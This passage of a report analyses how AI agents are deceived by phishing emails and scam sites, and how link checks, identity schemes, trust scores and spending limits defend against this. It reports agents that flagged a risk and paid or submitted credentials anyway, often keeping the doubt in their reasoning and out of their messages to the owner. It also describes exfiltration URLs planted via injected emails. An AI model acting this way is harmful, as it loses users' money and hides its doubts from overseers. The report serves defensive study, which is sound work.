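The agent correctly compares the domain of the sender's address with the domain of the page, but its instructions wrongly assume that a phisher can't make them match. A match shows only that the same party probably controls both, and that party may be the phisher.

Litvak measured the effect on 73 of the phishing emails, in which the sender and link shared a domain. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

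| Instructions | Ordinary phishing caught | Phishing with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task only | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Compare the domains and distrust the email's content | 92.4% | 46.5% |

The comparison rule cut detection by about half, and GPT-4o-mini's detection fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. With only 73 emails, the figure for any single model could be off by ten points or more, but the average drop is too large to be chance. Models with only the basic task did better on these emails than on ordinary phishing, probably because many of the ordinary phishing links led to well-known hosting platforms, which models tend to trust, whereas the matching domains had no such reputation.

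The models' explanations support this account, though less strongly than the paper suggests. Litvak reports that 98% of the longer explanations for missed emails cited the matching domains, but that figure comes from a keyword search that also counted phrases such as "no red flags". The narrower category of explanations that cited domain consistency makes up 65%. The models gave almost no explanation for another 176 of the 457 missed emails.

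The rule also blocks many honest emails whose links lead to another company's site. In the main test, 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails with different domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. An honest supplier that uses a payment company would therefore be more likely to be blocked than a fraudster who links to his own domain. If one in five of a firm's genuine invoices linked to an outside payment company, the false-alarm rate would rise from 3.8% to about 17%.

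Litvak tried to fix the rule by telling the models they could block an email despite a match if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the matching-domain emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones. The same instructions made Claude Haiku 4.5 block 67.6% of legitimate emails, so instructions that work for one model may not work for another.

Even with the repaired rule, the model has to guess about domains that it can't look up. GPT-4o-mini described linqapp.com as established and relevant to the service in the email, though Litvak lists the domain as registered by an attacker. Grok 4.1 connected rededigitalchevrolet.com.br with Chevrolet's official dealers in Brazil. The models judged the domains by how their names sounded. Litvak recommends checking domain age and lists of known threats, but did not test these checks. They would give the model facts that the email's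 author can't make up, although a fraudster can still buy an old domain cheaply.

### Agents that recognise the risk and proceed

ScamWorld sites deceived the agent in 492 attempts. In 220 of these (45%), the agent had named a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent noted that a site required a payment of 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid it. Another questioned sending a rental deposit to a private person, then sent it.

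Most agents that voiced a concern but went ahead gave the user's request as their reason. They sometimes treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee or an unknown payee. Many agents that stopped said that the same kind of request did not cover the site's terms. These stated reasons may not be what caused the decisions. Still, the owner can act on them by writing down what a request includes. An instruction to pay Harwick €1,840 at the address in the contract leaves less room for interpretation than an instruction to deal with the invoice.

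After raising a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 attempts involving payments, but in only 3 of 360 involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They seem to treat paying as a normal part of the task, but see a request for a password as dangerous in itself.

Older models were much less careful with private data. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout a user's personal details, including a payment card, a password and a US social security number. They then sent the models to 91 fake sites in about 7,500 sessions. With no guidance about privacy, the models submitted critical details in 72.7% of sessions.

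The researchers then tried a one-line privacy reminder, a phishing checklist, and an instruction to stop before every submission and consider whether the site was safe. These cut the rate to 62.4%, 51.9% and 49.4% respectively. Under the last instruction, the agents still submitted critical details in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had flagged the site as suspicious, compared with about 66% of those in which they had not. In one session, Llama 4 Scout submitted a social security number and card details and then reported that it strongly suspected a scam.

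Roy and colleagues decided in advance that a cut of 30 points would be enough, but the largest cut was 23.3. They also tested the agents on ten honest sites that asked for the same details, and the agents submitted no critical details to any of them. Roy and colleagues present this as evidence that agents don't fill in every form they see. It could also mean that the agents failed to finish legitimate tasks, which would make them less useful than the result suggests.

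The results of *ScamWorld* and this study differ on how readily agents give up passwords and similar details. The newer models in *ScamWorld* are one possible reason, but the sites, instructions and tools also differed. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a conference paper that tested twelve recent models, suggests that the problem persists. Even leading models gave private data to simple websites with no hidden instructions, despite being explicitly told not to share it.

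Agents can also follow a rule despite their own suspicions. In about a tenth of the longer explanations for missed phishing emails in PhishNChips, the model noticed something odd but relied on the matching domains. Grok 4.1 noted an unusual path in a link that contained the name of the bank Chase and ended in "china.php", but accepted the email because the domains were consistent.

An owner who relies on the agent's messages to learn of its doubts will miss many of them. In 164 of 220 deceived attempts in ScamWorld where the agent had a specific concern near the end, the concern appeared in its reasoning but in none of its messages. A check outside the model can hold the payment even if the agent never mentions its doubts.

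### What a warning buys

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details". In tests on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, this cut the share of attempts in which scam sites deceived the agent by 24 percentage points, to about 1%. On payment tasks the share fell from 34% to 2%. The sentence worked about equally well whether or not the agent had named a risk without it. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect overall. With that statement, agents gave a warning in 77 attempts where they had previously been deceived, but were deceived in 61 where they had previously given a warning.

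The warning also reduced completion on the legitimate sites by three points, from all 159 attempts to 154. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to a scam site, as in the earlier example. Among 10,000 payments, the warning would stop about three of the ten payments to scam sites and interrupt about 300 payments to legitimate ones. At the earlier figures of €5 per question and €1,840 per fraud, the interruptions would cost about €1,500 and the prevented frauds would save about €5,900. The warning would cost more than it saves if fewer than about one payment in 4,000 went to a scam site.

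The true drop on legitimate sites could be larger than three points, because 53 sites are too few to measure it precisely and other tests of caution found larger losses. When users in CredLeakBench asked GPT-5-mini to check an address before logging in, its leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it failed to attempt 46.9% of legitimate logins, compared with none after a neutral request. The effect of a warning also varies with its wording and the model. Roy and colleagues' one-line reminder about privacy lowered leaks by only about ten points.

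Asking the agent whether each site is a scam before it pays would catch more scams, but it has the base-rate problem described earlier. In ScamWorld's direct test, the models wrongly called about 4% of legitimate sites scams. If one site in 1,000 were a scam, only about 2% of the sites they called scams would actually be scams.

An agent that avoids a fraudulent link may still have a real bill to pay. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents could ignore a phishing email and log in through a trusted address instead, when the account really did need attention. The seven models succeeded in 0% to 27.7% of cases. GPT-5-mini, which did best, succeeded in 38.1% of cases when its records held the full login address and 17.3% when it had to find the official domain in an earlier email. For Harwick's invoices, the firm should therefore store the exact payment address, not just the company's domain.

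Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this test, but it also never logged in through the trusted address. It referred 722 of 768 cases to the user. The benchmark counts those as unfinished, but many owners would prefer a referral to a payment for an unexpected invoice of €1,840.

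## Checks, identity schemes and reputation scores in use

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that ChatGPT already runs in ordinary software, outside the language model. The check addresses the danger that an agent can give away private data just by opening a web address, which is a narrower problem than fraud.

### OpenAI's link check

An email might tell a firm's agent to open billing-desk.test/view?note= followed by the firm's card number. Opening that address sends the number to whoever runs billing-desk.test, who can read it in the server's logs. The firm may never notice, because an agent can send such a request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

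OpenAI's defence relies on a crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's records. If it is, the fetch goes ahead. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The address with the card number would fail because no public page links to it. The same check covers pages that OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research agent open, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

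OpenAI says that restricting agents to a list of well-known sites isn't enough protection. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. People also use far more sites than any list covers, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which teach users to click through without reading.

The first objection applies only to software that checks the initial address and ignores where it leads. The second objection is weaker for the firm in the invoice example, because it can list all its suppliers.

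OpenAI says the link check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that the site won't try to manipulate the user, or that the page contains no harmful instructions. A phishing page that the crawler has already found would pass. Harwick's genuine payment link might fail, because links to a single customer's invoice often contain a private code that doesn't appear on any public page. OpenAI doesn't report in either of its two articles how many leaks the check has stopped or how many harmless visits it has interrupted.

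### Blocklists and evasion

How many phishing pages a blocklist catches depends on where the pages are hosted. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022), Google Safe Browsing listed 74.2% of phishing pages on attackers' own domains, with a median delay of 51 minutes. It listed only 18.4% of those on free hosting platforms, with a median delay of six hours. The platforms and Google's methods have probably changed since then.

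Suppose one unfamiliar site in 1,000 is malicious. At these rates, finding no match would lower the chance that a site is malicious to about one in 3,900 if it is on an attacker's own domain, but only to about one in 1,200 if it is on a free hosting platform. Both figures overstate the blocklist's protection, because the rates include pages that Google listed only after the attack had begun.

Delay matters because phishing attacks are short. *Sunrise to Sunset*, an older study, found that an average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that detection came nine hours after the first visit. Blocklists also differ greatly in speed. Among the lists that Lim and colleagues compared, Phishing.Database added a domain a median of 64 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group did, and Phishunt.io a median of 931 days after. An agent that checked only one of these slower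 lists would nearly always be too late. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which revisited 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour over five months, calls for faster and more comprehensive countermeasures.

A site can also show a blocklist company's scanner a different page from the one it shows an agent, because a server can choose its response based on who seems to be asking. A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the page the scanner received on that visit. Every check that relies on content supplied by the site has the same weakness. A domain's creation date and the firm's own old invoices don't, because they don't come from the site.

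### Names tied to domains

In a declared identity scheme, a service publishes a name for itself and proves something about that name. Most schemes for agents and tools start with proof of control over a domain, as the official MCP registry does for some of its names.

DNS-AID lets organisations publish their agents and MCP servers in the domain name system, where other agents can find and verify them without a central registry. The security company Infoblox wrote the first version, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the scheme in May. An agent that already knows the domain harwick.example could use DNS-AID to find Harwick's official MCP server, which is safer than taking the address from an email.

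Another design puts the registry's own domain at the end of an agent's name. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), the registry verifies that an applicant controls abc.com, then lists its agent as abc.com.atiagent.cn. Software that reduces an address to its registered domain can't distinguish this name from a fraudulent one that puts a familiar name in front of an unrelated domain. An agent could use such names safely only if it kept a list of registries it trusts to verify them.

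Some services also sign a description of what they do. A2A, a protocol from Google through which agents exchange requests, supports this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that these signatures protect only the integrity of the description. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the text since the key's holder signed it, but a fraudster can sign a false description with their own key.

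A company that owns a domain ending controls every name under it. If a company called Harwick owned .harwick, an agent could accept any address with that ending as Harwick's without checking who registered the individual name. An attacker who broke into a server under the ending would also pass this check. The brand endings that companies applied for this year don't work yet, and a small business such as a paper merchant is unlikely to apply for one.

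### The Agent Name Service, step by step

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is the most detailed of these schemes. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in a draft standard from April. A registration authority confirms that an applicant controls a domain, issues a certificate for a named version of its agent, and records the registration in a public log that works much like Certificate Transparency. The draft expired in October. A steering committee at the Linux Foundation now develops the specification, which had grown to seven documents by November, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026).

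Suppose Harwick has registered an invoicing agent at billing.harwick.example. Under the April draft, the firm's agent can verify it as follows:

1. It connects and checks the server's certificate, as a browser would. Courtney and colleagues call this level Bronze.
2. It looks up a DNS record that contains the fingerprint of Harwick's certificate and compares the two. A match rules out a certificate that some authority issued to the wrong party. The record counts only if the domain uses DNSSEC, and without it the agent has to rely on the first check. This level is Silver.
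3. It reads a second DNS record, which gives the address of the registration's entry in the log, fetches the entry, and checks the registration authority's signature.
4. It recomputes the log's root hash from the entry and a short list of other hashes, about 30 for a log of a billion entries, and checks the log's signature on the root.
5. It checks that the registration is still active and that the certificate fingerprint in the entry matches the certificate from the first step. An agent that completes all five steps has reached Gold.

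The identity checks show that the firm's agent is connected to a server run by whoever controls harwick.example, and that a registration authority recorded this control. They don't show whether Harwick will deliver the paper.

The firm's agent may not even know that it has found the real Harwick. A registration requires only a domain, a version number, one service address and a request for a certificate. A fraudster who registered harwick-billing.example could supply these, switch on DNSSEC, and let the firm's agent reach Gold. Courtney and colleagues introduce their scheme with a nearly identical case, in which a company's agent must decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent that may be a lookalike with a valid certificate. Their checks would expose the lookalike only if the company already knew the supplier's domain or insisted on a verified organisation. The registration can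 include a company's Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for businesses, but the draft makes this optional.

ANS does more for continuity than approvals that nobody checks again. The registration authority retests control of the domain at each renewal and each new version, and must revoke the old registration if a different provider registers the same address. A monitoring service also compares the live DNS records with the log. If Harwick let its domain lapse, its DNS records would disappear, and if the domain check kept failing, the registration would be revoked.

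A sale of the domain is harder to notice. The monitor looks for a change in the registrant's details, but registrars now usually hide these. The buyer passes the domain check because they control the domain. If they also take over Harwick's account with the registration authority, they may pass all three tests.

ANS can also miss software changes. Harwick must register a new version whenever its agent's code changes, but ANS relies on Harwick to declare the change. Courtney and colleagues list proof of what software an agent is running as future work.

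Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured the effect of this gap in a simulation of the reverse case, where organisations checked the agents that called them. Identity and certificate checks never stopped an attack that secretly replaced the caller's language model, because the caller's key and certificate stayed the same. Comparing the running model with an approved record stopped every such attack, but the simulation made that comparison inside a single program. A firm dealing with Harwick over the internet would need a signed report of what Harwick's server was running, and a reason to believe the report.

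### The registrars' case

The strongest advocates of ANS sell domain names, and wide adoption would bring them customers because every agent in the scheme needs a domain name. The registrar GoDaddy founded the scheme and runs a registry for it, and Courtney works there.

In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, compares agents today to the early internet, when users had to know a server's numerical address. Domain names then gave each business a stable public name that no single company controlled. He argues that without an equivalent for agents, each large platform will build its own identity system, and its agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. He also describes a supplier that buys a company's purchasing agent, keeps its name and software, and steers it towards the supplier's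 own products.

The argument about openness is a good one, regardless of who profits from it. The draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority, a log or a scoring service, and a small merchant that already has a domain could join without a platform's permission. Courtney and colleagues concede that one company may run both the registration authority and the log for a given registration, and could then forge entries. Their main safeguard is to also publish the log's root hash on an independent ledger.

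The claims made for ANS go further than the April draft supports. Sine says businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but the draft leaves that check to future work. ANS also has the most trouble detecting changes like the sale in his own example. GoDaddy says its "ANS-verified" badge helps users distinguish vetted agents from potentially malicious ones, but every agent registered through its registry gets the badge. Some of the domains GoDaddy sells end up on blocklists, as Interisle found, and a test of domain control would not have excluded their buyers.

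### Trust scores

Identity alone does not show how an agent behaves, so ANS leaves that assessment to separate scoring services called Trust Index providers. They combine the agent's registered identity, third-party audits and compliance reports, and a record of its behaviour, such as completed transactions and disputes. They then publish a signed score.

Some inputs to the integrity score in the April draft are easy to supply. For example, an operator can raise its agent's score by hosting a description file on its own domain. The draft's sample file contains two claims in support of the agent, and the operator issued one of them. An independent firm's audit is much harder to fake, so a provider would produce a more useful score by giving audits much more weight.

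The behaviour layer in GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* scores an agent on its transaction success rate, response times and reports of malware. If attackers exploit an agent and its success rate collapses, its score falls at once, and other agents can refuse to connect before anyone revokes its certificate. That would help with a broken or crudely hacked service. But a payment to a swindler also succeeds technically, so it lowers the score only if a victim complains.

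Users also can't check how a provider calculated its score. In *Big names. Big announcement. All that AI. Same trust model from 1995* (2026), MolTrust makes this criticism of the Trust Index, which scores agents from 0 to 100. A signature proves which provider issued the score and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the calculation was sound. MolTrust sells a competing system whose score has much the same weakness. In the company's paper *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) acknowledges that a single organisation runs the registry that computes the score.

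Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes a clearer arrangement for AGTP, another draft protocol for agents. An agent's tier records how strongly its identity has been verified, and a separate score between 0 and 1 records how it has behaved. A fully verified agent can score 0.30 and an unverified one 0.85. New agents start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a lack of history counts neither for nor against them. An agent that received both the tier and the score could ask for a strongly verified identity before sending a password and a good record before paying in advance.

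Hood recommends that a score used for a purchase be no more than 30 seconds old, but lets issuers refresh scores for such transactions every five minutes. A score refreshed that rarely would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time. The method of computing the score is still a placeholder. No published test appears to show whether agents with high scores, under either scheme, cheat less often than agents with low ones.

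### Ratings that cost less than six cents

Public ratings for agents already exist on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. Researchers have measured how easily people can manipulate these ratings. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain, and its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026. It has separate registries for identities, feedback, and requests for independent checks of an agent's work.

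*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports measurements by Xiong and colleagues of feedback records for agents on three blockchains. More than 98% of the records declared neither a payment nor a task, so they don't show that the reviewer had ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, which may mean that one person controls them.

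| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in possible coordinated campaigns | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one top rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The first row is probably the least certain, because strangers who bought their cryptocurrency from the same exchange can share a first source of money, and the figures may include some of them unless the researchers allowed for this. The second row shows that filtering out suspicious reviewers might work on Ethereum, where most rated agents would keep some feedback, but would leave little feedback on the other two chains.

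Suppose a buyer's agent accepts only sellers with a score of at least 90 out of 100. On each of the three chains, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above that threshold.

A longer record would help only a little. If the score is a simple average, an agent with 50 ratings averaging 80 needs another 50 ratings of 100 to reach 90. On Ethereum, these would cost about $2.75, plus a small amount to set up the accounts that send them. An aged domain costs several times as much.

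### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a protocol that replaces public reputation scores with a limit on how much each buyer can lose. Agents state how much money they would trust particular other agents with. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of these statements connects the buyer to the seller and has enough unused capacity to cover the payment.

Suppose the firm trusts one business partner for €2,000 and another for €1,000, and the partners trust Harwick for €1,200 and €800. The firm can pay Harwick up to €2,000. A payment of €1,840 could use €1,200 of capacity through the first partner and €640 through the second. The protocol reserves those amounts as it makes the payment, so nobody can use the same capacity twice. If the firm later reports that Harwick delivered, or gives neutral feedback, the capacity becomes available again, but if it reports fraud, the capacity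 is permanently lost.

Suppose a fraudster creates 10,000 agents that trust each other for millions, while honest agents trust the whole group for only €50. Every route from an honest buyer to the fraudster must cross one of the links that make up that €50, so honest buyers can never have more than €50 at risk with the group. The fraudster can't raise this limit with fake accounts or fake praise, only by persuading honest agents to trust him with more.

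The fraudster could instead attack as a buyer, paying honest sellers and then reporting fraud to destroy the capacity between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this by capping route length and making an attacker earn capacity through real payments to honest sellers. With routes of at most five links, each euro of the attacker's capacity can destroy at most four euros of other agents' capacity.

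In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the calculated limit. That limit follows from the design, so the tests mostly confirm that the program does what the proof requires. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

The protocol solves only part of the original problem. It depends on honest starting members, and somebody has to choose them. A new seller can buy a first link from one of these members, so honest newcomers pay for the harm that dishonest ones do, as they would with the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model. A seller who earns trust honestly can still cheat, up to the capacity he has earned. AgentValve also handles only payments in a single digital currency on a blockchain, so the firm couldn't use it for an ordinary invoice.

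### Limiting what an agent may do

A firm can cap its losses without a network of trust by limiting its own agent's powers. These limits hold even when every signal about a site is wrong. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so separate software limits how much the worker can refund to each one. Filtering out manipulation beforehand is much harder. One manipulative email that outside researchers reported in 2025 succeeded against ChatGPT half the time in testing, and filters that look for malicious text usually miss elaborate attacks like this.

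In Kroehl's example, a signed file allows a shopping agent to place orders but bars it from the shop's administration pages. The file limits the value of each transaction, allows 20 transactions an hour between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and expires after three months. It also requires the other party to have a trust score of at least 60. That requirement helps only if the score is reliable, but the other limits don't depend on judging the other party.

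The example has no limit on total spending. If the firm let its agent pay up to €2,000 at a time, 20 times an hour, a deceived agent could lose €40,000 in an hour. A monthly limit for each payee would cause the firm little trouble, because it knows roughly how much paper it buys.

Such limits require the agent to have its own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If an agent logs in with its owner's password, a firm can't easily limit the agent without also limiting the owner.

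Some experimental evidence supports enforcing rules outside the model. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, which covered 14 kinds of attack and five models, the full set of checks, including a rule check on each action, raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%. The checks added less than a millisecond per request.

The main cost of requiring approval is the owner's time. Suppose the firm requires approval for every payment over €500 and receives 40 such invoices a month. If each approval takes €5 worth of the owner's time, the rule costs €200 a month and pays for itself only if it prevents a fraud the size of the Harwick invoice about every nine months. Most of those approvals would be for suppliers the firm has paid many times. If the firm instead requires approval only for a new payee, a changed payment address or an unusual amount, the owner might have only a few requests to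 review each month, but the firm would be relying on its stored addresses being correct.

A fraudster who learns that the agent pays up to €500 without approval can send an invoice for €480, and another the following week under a different name. The monthly limit for each payee would not block the second invoice, so the firm also needs a limit on the total it pays to new payees.
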